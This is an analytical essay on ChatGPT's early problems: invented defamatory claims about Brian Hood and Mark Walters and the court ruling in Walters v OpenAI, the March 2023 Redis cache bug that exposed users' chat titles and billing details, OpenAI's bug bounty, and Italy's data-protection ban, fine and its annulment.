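ChatGPT's inventions could also harm people who had never used it. Members of the public told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal. Its output also included a claim that he had gone to prison. Hood was actually the whistleblower in the case, as the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) pointed out. He threatened to sue OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023).

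Hood later dropped the case, explaining in The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* that he could not afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would have cost, so his complaint never established whether OpenAI was liable. In Europe, people in his position could also rely on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

A court did rule on a similar complaint by Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what followed. When Riehl pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started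 a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link. It replied that it could not open links, but after he made further attempts it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzling its money.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 in what was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). She gave three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen its press release about the lawsuit, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

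Walters also argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make such mistakes. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes Cason's reply that this argument would make OpenAI liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". She had a point, since nobody could offer a language model to the public under that rule. But Walters presented no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert witness. We can therefore learn little from the ruling about whether OpenAI's precautions in November 2022 were good enough. Goldman also notes that OpenAI is so dominant that it largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

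### What a warning can do

OpenAI's warnings helped it win the Walters case. Riehl had seen one when he signed up, and the terms he agreed to contained another. A third, below the box where he typed, read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". According to the think tank AEI, Cason also considered ChatGPT's own statement that it could not open the link.

The warnings worked as a defense in court because Riehl already distrusted ChatGPT. He had seen it give "flat-out fictional" answers before, and he checked this one. He was the kind of early adopter Nick Turley described to The Verge, one who is comfortable with the chatbot's limits and double-checks what it writes.

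Many other early users did not behave like this. The people posting on Stack Overflow in the first week were mostly programmers, the group Turley had in mind when he contrasted early adopters with people who "aren't engineers", yet they posted thousands of unreliable answers. Schwartz had practised law for about 30 years and knew of free websites where he could look up a case. Halpern (2023) wrote in The New Yorker that students were among the most avid early users even though they knew that chatbots make mistakes. A computer scientist writing for the World Economic Forum (2023) often heard from people who, like Schwartz, thought of language models as "super Googles" that look answers up.

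These examples don't show what share of users checked their answers, and people who checked successfully had nothing to report. But they do show that Turley's description was too generous, even for the first week.

A general warning does not tell users which answers are false. If 5 percent are, someone who checks ten answers has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably stop checking. If the model improves and only 1 percent are false, that chance rises to about 90 percent, so better models can make people less careful. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts its answers.

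The wording was also mild. OpenAI wrote on its homepage that ChatGPT "may occasionally generate incorrect information", one of nine points about what it could and could not do. The Verge objected in *OpenAI isn't doing enough to make ChatGPT's limitations clear* that the same warning would suit almost any source of information. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman was blunter on Twitter, where he wrote that it was a mistake to use ChatGPT for anything important. His warning would have been better for the homepage because it told people what not to do.

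Even a perfect warning would have done little for Hood. A warning is meant for the person reading an answer, and it helps the person described only by making the reader a little less likely to believe the answer.

### Whether OpenAI could have avoided it

More testing would not have removed hallucinations. Large tests help find rare faults, but this one was so common that a few friends using the prototype would have encountered it, and OpenAI had already described it publicly.

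A narrower test might still have been worthwhile. OpenAI could have asked ChatGPT for 200 court decisions or academic references and checked within a few days whether each one existed. If a large share did not, it could have warned people specifically about references, or trained the model to decline such requests. OpenAI published no figures of this kind, so nobody outside the company knows whether it ran such a test.

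OpenAI could also have limited the chatbot to certain tasks. Riehl's first conversation suggests that a tool that only summarised text supplied by the user would have avoided many invented facts. It would not have avoided them all, since InstructGPT had still made things up in 21 percent of its answers on tasks like this. A coding assistant, one of the alternatives the team debated, would have helped less, judging by Stack Overflow's experience.

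Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven that a language model needs to behave very differently in a search engine than when it is "just meant to be a playful chatbot", and that single factual errors had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft. The distinction is sensible, but ChatGPT's users did not observe it. Schwartz used ChatGPT as a search engine because nothing on the page prevented it.

Linking answers to sources was a more promising option, and OpenAI had already tried it with WebGPT. Kalai and colleagues list the WebGPT study among those in which search reduced hallucinations, but the ChatGPT team left search out. Adding it would have made the service slower and more expensive when OpenAI was short of computing power. It also would not have eliminated hallucinations, because a model can still guess when its search finds nothing useful. But users can open a link far more quickly than they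 can investigate a claim with no source.

Admitting users in stages would have helped more than delaying the launch by a few months. A short delay makes sense when a fix is close, and OpenAI had none in sight. Two years after the launch, Turley still called hallucinations a problem and named accuracy as one of the team's three priorities for 2025. A staged launch would have helped because much of the early damage came from the volume of bad answers. Stack Overflow's volunteers could probably have dealt with a few dozen a week while they worked out a policy.

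### Guessing in later models

Popular chatbots were still inventing facts in May 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, each made up a title and gave the wrong year. Only ChatGPT named the right university.

One way to measure this habit is to take only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculate how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. If $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $D$ the number of questions declined, this guessing rate is:

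$$h = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer false answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and has a guessing rate of 60 percent, so it gives false answers to 6 of the remaining 10. Another model answers only 40 correctly and has a guessing rate of 15 percent, so it gives false answers to 9 of the remaining 60.

A developer can also lower the rate by making the model less useful, which the figure would not show. OpenAI warned in 2022 that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer, and those refusals also count as $D$.

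## The March 2023 bug that showed users each other's data

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT's website began showing some users other users' data, including the titles of their conversations and parts of their billing details. Refusal training, the moderation filter and the usage policies could not have prevented this, because the fault lay in the software that fetches stored data for each user, not in the language model.

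### How Ben could see Anna's conversations

OpenAI explained the fault in a report on 24 March. To avoid checking its database for every request, the company kept copies of user information in a cache, a fast temporary store that ran on the open-source program Redis. ChatGPT's servers reached the cache through redis-py, a free code library. They used its asynchronous version, which lets a server do other work while it waits for a reply.

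Redis-py keeps a shared pool of open connections to the cache. To look something up, the server takes a connection, sends a request, reads the reply and returns the connection to the pool. The next request on that connection may come from a different user. Each connection behaves like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. The server matches replies to requests only by order, so it must read every reply.

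Suppose Anna opens ChatGPT and the server requests her conversation titles from the cache. The server cancels the request after sending it but before reading the reply, perhaps because she has closed the page. The connection returns to the pool with her titles still unread, and the server next uses it for Ben.

| Server's request | Replies waiting | What the server reads |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's titles, cancelled after sending | Anna's titles | Nothing |
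| Ben's titles | Anna's titles, then Ben's titles | Anna's titles, which Ben sees |
| Ben's account settings | Ben's titles, then Ben's settings | Ben's titles, which are the wrong type of data, so Ben gets an error |

drago-balto (2023), in *Off by 1*, a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub, demonstrated the fault with a short program. It stored the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar, cancelled a request for foo, and then asked for bar. Redis-py returned "foo". Later requests on the same connection also got the reply meant for the one before.

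According to OpenAI, most of these mix-ups caused a server error, and the user had to try again. A server expecting a number can't use a list of titles. Another user's data got through only when it happened to be of the type the server expected. If a share $q_i$ of requests asks for data of type $i$, and successive requests on a connection are independent, the chance that two in a row ask for the same type is:

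$$P = \sum_i q_i^2$$

With ten equally common types, $P$ is 0.1, so nine mix-ups in ten would cause an error. If half of all requests asked for one type and the rest were spread evenly over five others, $P$ would be 0.3. These shares are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the actual ones. The errors were annoying but protected people's data, while the server handled the harmful mix-ups as successful lookups.

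### The morning of 20 March

At 1 a.m. Pacific time, OpenAI made a change to its server that unintentionally caused a spike in cancelled requests. It did not explain what the change was. The times below, converted to Pacific time, come from its report and status logs, including *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | Server change; cancellations rise |
| 2:18 to 3:17 a.m. | A first full outage |
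| 9:41 a.m. | First notice of the main outage |
| 10:00 a.m. | End of the nine-hour window in which OpenAI says billing data was at risk |
| 11:58 a.m. | OpenAI announces that it has found the cause |
| 1:12 p.m. | OpenAI begins rolling out a fix "as capacity allows" |
| 2:14 p.m. | ChatGPT is back, without conversation histories |
| 7:54 p.m. | Service fully restored, but some histories still missing |

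OpenAI (2023) did not give a cause for the short overnight outage. The outage began 78 minutes after the server change, and most corrupted connections produced errors, so the outage and the change may well be related. If so, engineers had a sign of trouble more than seven hours before the window closed.

OpenAI seems to have learned of the leak from its users. The BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* reports that some had posted pictures on Reddit and Twitter of chat histories they said were not theirs. A spokesperson said OpenAI disabled the chatbot after hearing such reports, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Shut Down ChatGPT to Fix Bug Exposing User Chat Titles* (2023). OpenAI later improved its logging to identify when the fault was occurring, which suggests the earlier logs had not made this obvious.

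On 22 March, Sam Altman called the bug a "significant issue" and said OpenAI had fixed it, according to Rappler's *ChatGPT owner OpenAI fixes significant issue exposing user chat titles*. Users permanently lost access to their chat history from the nine-hour window. By 24 March, OpenAI had also discovered the billing leak and contacted the subscribers it might have affected.

### What the bug exposed, and to whom

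Users could see conversation titles from another active user's history in the ChatGPT sidebar. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the substance of the conversations was not visible, though even a title can reveal that someone is asking about a divorce or an illness. Three days later, OpenAI said that the first message of a new conversation might also have appeared in someone else's history if both people were active around the same time.

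The billing leak involved subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. A subscriber who opened the "Manage my subscription" page during the window might have seen another active subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI also sent some subscription confirmation emails, which included the card type and last four digits, to the wrong people. Neither the page nor the emails showed full card numbers.

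OpenAI said the bug might have made billing data visible for 1.2 percent of the Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. That is an upper limit on exposure during that period, because someone else had to open the wrong page or email at the wrong moment. OpenAI believed the number of people whose data anyone saw was "extremely low". In a Twitter announcement quoted in SlashGear's *Why Privacy Fears Took ChatGPT Offline This Week* (2023), OpenAI simplified the 1.2 percent figure to a share of all Plus users, which would be a larger number of people.

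The figure covers only billing data. OpenAI published no figure for people whose chat titles appeared in other accounts, a group that could include free users. It also said that both kinds of billing leak might have happened before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any earlier cases. That is plausible, because the server change made an existing fault more frequent.

The window fell mostly at night in California but covered the working day in western Europe and the evening in East Asia. South Korea's data protection authority found that the leak affected 687 Korean users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, and fined OpenAI for breaking its reporting obligations. Italy's authority also addressed the leak.

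### A fault that programmers had already reported

The fault was already publicly known, though OpenAI's report could give the impression that nobody had known about it. On 17 March, three days before the leak, drago-balto described it publicly, and a week later confirmed that it was the one that had hit ChatGPT. drago-balto's report generalised an earlier one from 7 February, merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, about cancelled requests that left later ones stuck. A proposed repair, *Fix handling of CancelledError by async client*, had also explained how one unread reply mixed up all those that followed, but the maintainers had not adopted it.

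ikonst's *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection* (2022) described a closely related fault in redis-py's synchronous code in December 2022. Redis-py used to close a connection after any interruption, which is safe because a new connection has no old replies waiting. Developers had since removed that protection twice, most recently in version 4.2. The contributor who made the latest change wanted programs to be able to resume an interrupted read, and argued that the code using a connection should decide whether to close it. His critics replied that this code often could not tell that the connection was unusable. The contributor accepted that he might have broken something, and thought better tests would probably have caught it.

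The critics had the stronger argument for a shared cache. Reopening a connection costs little, while reusing a bad one can reveal private data.

Still, it would be harsh to blame OpenAI for missing a three-day-old report about one of the many open-source packages a large website uses. The flaw's official severity score was also low. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists it as 3.7 out of 10. Such a score rates the flaw in the library and doesn't account for what a particular company keeps in its cache.

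OpenAI's clearer mistake was to trust the cache's reply without checking whose data it contained. If each cached record includes its owner's account number, the server can compare it with the account number of the person making the request. The server would then have discarded Anna's titles and looked up Ben's in the database. This check would have caught the mix-up whatever its cause, so OpenAI could have prevented the leak without knowing about this particular fault.

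More testing before launch might not have revealed the fault, because it depends on cancelling a request within a fraction of a second. drago-balto had to add a delay of a tenth of a second between the program and Redis to reproduce it reliably. A review of how the site kept accounts separate would have been more likely to find the problem, because a reviewer could have noticed the missing check without triggering the fault.

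### How much rapid growth contributed

ChatGPT was having reliability problems before the leak. OpenAI's *ChatGPT outage* (2023) reports that the whole service went down on 27 February while engineers struggled with an unstable database, and that paying customers got access back before everyone else. IsDown's *Missing conversation history in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that many users could not see their conversation history for about eight hours on 8 March. OpenAI released GPT-4 six days before the leak.

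Some details of the leak also point to growth. OpenAI spread its cache over several Redis servers to share the load, and afterwards enlarged and strengthened the cluster to reduce connection errors "at extreme load". A busy site also encounters rare software faults more often, just as it produces rare bad answers more often. In the December discussion, an engineer from Lyft's bicycle and scooter business recalled that a single server there took perhaps a day to enter a broken state, and that colleagues often shut it down and moved on. At that rate, a company with a thousand such servers would see about a thousand failures a day.

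The fault also affected Lyft, so it did not require ChatGPT's growth. The immediate trigger was a server change by OpenAI, and nothing published shows whether engineers rushed it to cope with traffic. The missing check would have been a risk even with a tenth as many users, but growth very probably made the leak larger and may have made it more likely.

### Repairs and the bug bounty

OpenAI added checks that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. It also tested its fix extensively, searched its logs to make sure that messages were available only to the right users, and combined several sources of data to identify the people it needed to notify.

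The repair to redis-py took longer. OpenAI had sent the library's maintainers a patch and announced on 24 March that the bug was fixed, but drago-balto could still reproduce it in the patched version, 4.5.3. In a second report, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state*, drago-balto wrote that the patch protected only pipelines, which send several commands together. Single commands could still receive the wrong reply. The maintainers released a fuller fix, *4.5.4*, on 29 March. In drago-balto's test, this version opened a new connection after a cancellation and returned the right data.

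OpenAI had also described the fault too narrowly, saying it appeared only when redis-py connected to a cluster of Redis servers. Drago-balto's program used the ordinary asynchronous client with a single server. Other companies with that setup could have read OpenAI's report and wrongly concluded that they were safe. ChatGPT was better protected by then, because its new ownership checks did not depend on the library being correct.

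On 11 April, three weeks after the leak, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Rewards ranged from $200 to $20,000, and the company Bugcrowd handled submissions and payments. SC Media reported that on its first day the programme paid an average of $1,287.50 for each of 14 findings, or about $18,000 in total.

A bug bounty works best for flaws that last long enough for outsiders to find and reproduce. It might not have caught the March leak, which became common only after the server change and which users could not trigger at will. But the bounty gave security researchers a clear place to report flaws and a reason to keep looking for them.

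The programme excluded most of the faults that had made ChatGPT notorious. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* lists jailbreaks such as DAN among the exclusions, along with getting the model to say bad things or explain how to do bad things. OpenAI would pay for such a finding only if it also had a verifiable security effect. In rules quoted by TechTarget, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and directed people to a separate form.

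This distinction was sensible because an engineer can correct a faulty ownership check and test the correction, whereas blocking one version of DAN left users free to write another. But it meant that people who found jailbreaks were still unpaid. OpenAI has since opened a separate safety bounty, which still excludes general jailbreaks, and it sometimes runs private campaigns that pay for specific kinds, such as those that get biological weapons advice out of ChatGPT.

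## Missing data-protection groundwork and Italy's temporary ban

News of the March 2023 leak led the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to look into ChatGPT. Most of the problems it found were unrelated to the bug behind the leak. OpenAI had released the chatbot in Europe before doing much of the preparation that the GDPR requires. On 30 March, ten days after the leak, the Garante ordered a temporary ban.

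The fullest account of OpenAI's preparation is decision 755 of 2 November 2024, in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined the company €15 million. A Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. The Garante then took the text off its website, describing the removal as temporary in a notice, but the Italian legal site Diritto Bancario has an archived copy. The Garante's legal findings no longer have force because of the annulment. The dates and documents in the decision are still good evidence, because the court did not examine the facts and most of them came from OpenAI.

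### What the GDPR required and what OpenAI had done

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is public on the web. OpenAI held such information in its users' accounts and conversations, and it had also trained its models on text that mentioned many people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99 percent of the data in the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

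Under the GDPR, a company must choose a legal basis for each use of personal data before that use begins. The six bases include consent, a contract with the person and the company's "legitimate interest". A company relying on legitimate interest doesn't need permission, but it must weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, and they can object. It must also be able to prove that it met these requirements.

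OpenAI said its legal basis was contract for providing the service and legitimate interest for training its models. But it and its outside lawyers began documenting their reliance on legitimate interest only on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, as part of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The GDPR requires this written risk analysis before any use of data likely to put people's rights at high risk. The first draft of the DPIA is dated 24 February 2023, 86 days after the launch. OpenAI described the draft as covering training on users' conversations, which were only a small part of the personal data involved.

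OpenAI later told the Garante that its privacy policy of November 2022 had already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. But in its written defence, it said the update of 14 March 2023 was the one that mentioned this basis explicitly. The Garante also asked for OpenAI's assessment of legitimate interest and received an undated copy. It concluded that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before the launch. OpenAI may well have had legitimate interest in mind all along, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company.

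The Garante also criticised what OpenAI told people about the use of their data. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and the link appeared too late for new users to read it before entering their details. The policy listed improving the services and conducting research among the purposes for using data. The Garante thought few readers would realise this meant training a language model on their conversations. The launch pop-up did say that trainers might read conversations, but the Garante held that this could only supplement the policy.

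Users could opt out of training from the first day by writing to OpenAI's support staff, and from February 2023 through an online form. People who had never used ChatGPT received no notice and at first had no way to opt out. This was the most serious gap, because someone whose name appears on an old web page has no reason to look for a policy on OpenAI's site.

OpenAI did not check that users met its minimum age of 13, or that those under 18 had the parental permission its terms required. The privacy policy gave only an email address for reporting that a child under 13 had provided data. OpenAI had chosen contract as a legal basis for processing data, and the Garante argued that it could not show its contracts with teenagers were valid if nobody checked ages or permissions. The same choice led the Garante to drop its charge under the GDPR's special rule on children's consent, which applies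 only when consent is the legal basis.

A company that discovers a data breach must normally notify the competent authority within 72 hours. A user reported the leak to OpenAI at 7:50 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March. On 23 March OpenAI notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission, with a breakdown by country that listed 440 people in Italy. It emailed everyone potentially affected the next day but never notified the Garante.

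OpenAI sent the notice to Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which lets a company established in one EU country deal mainly with that country's authority. That authority leads cross-border cases and consults the others. But OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary only on 24 March, the day after it sent the notice. The Garante held that until OpenAI was established in the EU, it had to notify the authority of every member state where the leak affected people. OpenAI's mistake did little harm, since it told the 440 affected Italians about the leak directly.

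### The ban and its nine conditions

The Garante's president alone issued the order of 30 March, as an urgent measure, and the other members confirmed it on 8 April. The order temporarily barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. The grounds were the missing notice, the missing legal basis for training, the lack of an age check and the inaccurate personal data in ChatGPT's answers.

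On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet, and its leaders spoke to the Garante's members by video two days later. The Garante then set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the ban as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven. The table lists the conditions with OpenAI's responses, as decision 755 describes them.

| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
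|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Added explanations to its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let users and non-users object to training on data from third parties | 30 April | Opened an online form for people in Europe |
| 3. Let people correct false data about themselves or, if that is impossible, have it erased | 30 April | Accepted requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
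| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration | 30 April | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. Let users object to training on their conversations | 30 April | Made an opt-out form available |
| 7. Ask for users' ages and turn away those under age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
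| 8. Submit a plan for verifying ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose a supplier in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices without prior agreement |

OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day after a ban of about four weeks. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, gives the same date for the Garante's announcement.

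OpenAI met most of these conditions within 17 days of the order, using web pages and forms. Even a small staff could have done this work before the launch. The Garante did not settle the much harder question of whether legitimate interest justifies training on personal data from the web. Its fifth condition let OpenAI choose either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis, subject to later review.

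Two of the responses were weaker than the conditions suggest. The seventh condition was about excluding minors, but OpenAI let in anyone aged 13 to 17 who confirmed having a parent's consent, and a child could lie to get past this check. The third condition was hard to meet because OpenAI could not look up a false claim in the model and correct it, as it could in a database. It said it tried to correct such errors through further training and otherwise blocked information about the person from ChatGPT's answers. For someone like Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to bribery, a block would stop the false claim but also remove true information about him.

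Even so, the ban achieved a good deal. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary critical of Europe's enforcement record, describes the changes that followed as concrete improvements to a product with a huge audience. OpenAI made them within weeks, long before any fine. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations that spring, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, set up a ChatGPT task force on 13 April.

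### The disputes that followed

The ninth condition required OpenAI to tell the public, through radio, television, newspapers and the internet, that it had probably collected their data for training and that they could have it erased. This was meant to reach people who would never see a notice on OpenAI's site. OpenAI had to agree on the content with the Garante first.

On 15 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that La Repubblica had published an interview with Mira Murati, and that OpenAI had bought space in the printed editions of La Repubblica and La Stampa. It had also made a web page for users and proposed producing a video with the Garante. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not consulted it, and asked for a new plan by the next day, a deadline it later extended to 23 May. OpenAI then offered messages on national television and radio,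 but in June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the intended public. It also refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

OpenAI said it had misunderstood the order, had no marketing department and had never run such a campaign. Its inexperience is believable, since it had hardly advertised anything. But the order clearly required OpenAI to agree the content with the Garante beforehand, and its inexperience gave it more reason to ask. The Garante also made cooperation difficult by giving OpenAI a single day to draft a national campaign and then taking a month to answer the revised proposal.

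The discussion about age checks was more constructive. On 31 May OpenAI listed several possible methods of checking age, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit cards and AI that estimates age, and pointed out that European authorities had no common position. The Garante told it to choose one or more by September. OpenAI chose the British age verification company Yoti and, after a short trial, settled on three options for users in Italy. They could take a selfie from which Yoti's software estimated their age, scan an identity document, or authorise a temporary 30-pence charge on a credit card in their own name.

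Under this arrangement, Yoti gave OpenAI only a session number and whether the person had passed. It deleted selfies immediately, and identity documents at the end of the session or after 25 hours. This mattered because an age check can create a new privacy risk. If OpenAI had collected passports itself, a leak like the one in March could have exposed them.

The selfie was the least intrusive option but also the least exact. OpenAI gave its absolute error as 1.79 years. If this is an average, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is:

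$$\sigma = 1.79 \times \sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 2.24 \text{ years}$$

A child who has just turned 12 would then have about a 33 percent chance of passing as 13 or older. If OpenAI instead required an estimated age of at least 16, that chance would fall to about 4 percent, but about 81 percent of children who had just turned 14 would fail and need another way to prove their age. These figures are illustrative, since the error may vary with age. Based on them, a selfie probably works best as a first step, with a document check for anyone close to the limit. Even a rough estimate is harder to get around than a form that asks for a date of birth.

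OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required an age verification system and that it had adopted one voluntarily. The Garante replied that the lack of a common European standard did not excuse doing nothing. It later fined OpenAI for having no age check before the ban, but did not penalise it over the Yoti system.

### The fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024 and heard its defence that spring. It adopted decision 755 on 2 November and published it on 20 December. The fine had three parts:

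| Violation | Fine | Garante's view of its seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age checks | €9,000,000 | High |
| Failure to notify the Garante of the leak | €320,000 | Low |
| Failure to carry out the information campaign as ordered | €5,680,000 | High |

The Garante grouped the first three violations because they arose from the same conduct, so their combined fine could not exceed the maximum for the most serious one, which was 4 percent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover. The company had reported turnover of about $1.03 billion (€948 million) for 2023, so the limit was about €37.9 million. The total fine came to 1.58 percent of turnover, and OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half within 60 days.

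The Garante rated the first group as serious, citing ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023. It gave more weight to the people whose information was in the training data, who potentially included every Italian with information on the public web. It treated the leak much more leniently because the bug came from an open-source library, exposed ordinary kinds of data and potentially affected only 440 Italians, and because OpenAI acted quickly.

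The penalty over the campaign is the hardest to justify. It was almost 18 times the penalty for the breach notice and more than a third of the total. The Garante said this violation was serious because the service's return had depended on the campaign. That is only partly true, because the campaign was one of the nine conditions but the order allowed ChatGPT to return once OpenAI had met the first seven. Ignoring an authority's order is serious in itself, and the campaign was the main way to reach people who had never used ChatGPT. But OpenAI had made an attempt, which failed partly because of coordination problems.

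As a further sanction, the Garante ordered a new information campaign, this time for six months. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary also questions whether the fine was proportionate, since €15 million was close to the €20 million that Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass surveillance with biometric data, had to pay.

The Garante left two issues to Ireland's regulator, which by then had become the lead authority for OpenAI. One was whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training. The other was ChatGPT's false statements about people, which the Garante regarded as a continuing violation because OpenAI was still working on accuracy. The EDPB's task force had taken a similar view in May 2024, writing that warnings help users avoid taking false answers as true but do not release OpenAI from the duty to keep personal data accurate.

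### "Research preview" as a legal defence

OpenAI's main defence was that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had not planned or expected a major consumer service. It argued that the GDPR began to apply only when people in the EU discovered ChatGPT and used it as a service, and said it had worked quickly to comply from then on. Sam Altman also used the "research preview" label to explain why he had not told the board about the launch.

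The argument depends on how the GDPR treats companies outside the EU. The law covers them if they offer goods or services to people in the EU, and EDPB guidelines say that they must intend to do so. The Garante replied that the company makes the offer, so the GDPR could not start to apply only later, when users found the product. It inferred OpenAI's intention from ChatGPT being online, free, easy to use and available in the EU. It added that OpenAI's lawyers had not begun work on the GDPR until six weeks after the launch.

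The Garante was right that the GDPR doesn't apply to a website just because Europeans find it, but its evidence that OpenAI intended to serve them was weaker. The EU Court of Justice has looked for signs such as advertising aimed at a member state, and OpenAI had no Italian advertising or interface. Millions of websites are free, easy to use and open to Europeans without being aimed at them. But OpenAI let Europeans open accounts and wanted feedback from a diverse set of users. Even if the GDPR had applied only from 11 January 2023, when OpenAI's lawyers began to prepare for it, the company would still have had no age check and no notice for non-users on 30 March.

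OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's popularity is a weaker excuse here than it was for the overloaded servers or the small trust-and-safety team, because a company needs a legal basis to process personal data whether it has 50,000 users or 50 million. OpenAI had also collected the training text before anyone used the chatbot, so the number of people whose data it contained did not depend on ChatGPT's popularity.

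OpenAI also said it had been open about its training data for years, in more than 170 posts, papers and other documents. The Garante asked why ordinary people would have read them. It also noted that this argument conflicted with OpenAI's first one. If OpenAI worked in a specialised field and did not expect public attention, it could hardly have expected the public to read its research papers.

In its defence, OpenAI also pointed out that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023 and suddenly had to answer many data protection authorities at once. The Garante replied that under EU guidelines, a company must have resources suited to the nature and complexity of its business and can't use a lack of them to excuse violations. This seems fair, because OpenAI chose when to launch and whether to include Europe. It could have kept European users out until the assessments were ready, just as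 it blocked Italian users in March.

OpenAI also pointed out that the violations had lasted only four months, that it had received no complaints during that period and that it had not gained financially from them. The Garante answered that the violations had ended only because it intervened, and that launching without the required safeguards had given OpenAI an advantage over its competitors. The absence of complaints proves little, since most of the people affected did not know that OpenAI had their data. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had broken the law through gross negligence, not deliberately.

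### The Rome judgment

OpenAI challenged decision 755 on ten grounds before the Tribunale di Roma, the city's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated the GDPR.

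The outcome of the case depended on a change in OpenAI's EU status during the investigation. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary in March 2023 and opened a Dublin office that September. It then told European users that the subsidiary would become responsible for their data on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* described this as an effort to reduce friction with regulators. On 15 February, 20 days after the Garante sent its charges, the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU, which brought OpenAI into the one-stop shop.

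The GDPR doesn't specify what happens to cases already open at that point. The EDPB said in a 2019 opinion that pending proceedings pass to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations. It had therefore sent those matters to Ireland and kept the ones it considered complete, such as the missed breach notice.

The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected this distinction. The EDPB's opinion says the problem arises "mainly" with continuing violations, which she reasoned does not mean "only". In her view, the deciding factor was whether an authority had already made its final decision when the company gained its EU establishment. The Garante had not, so it should have sent the whole case to Dublin. She added that a court should not have to examine the violations just to find out which authority is competent. Other authorities had passed their OpenAI cases to Ireland.

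The judgment does not undo the temporary ban. OpenAI had not asked the court to annul it, and the judge accepted that the Garante had opened the penalty proceedings lawfully. She also noted that the GDPR lets national authorities take urgent provisional measures even when another country's authority leads the case. An authority could therefore order a temporary stop in an emergency, although it might have to leave any later fine to the lead authority.

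### Arguments over the judgment

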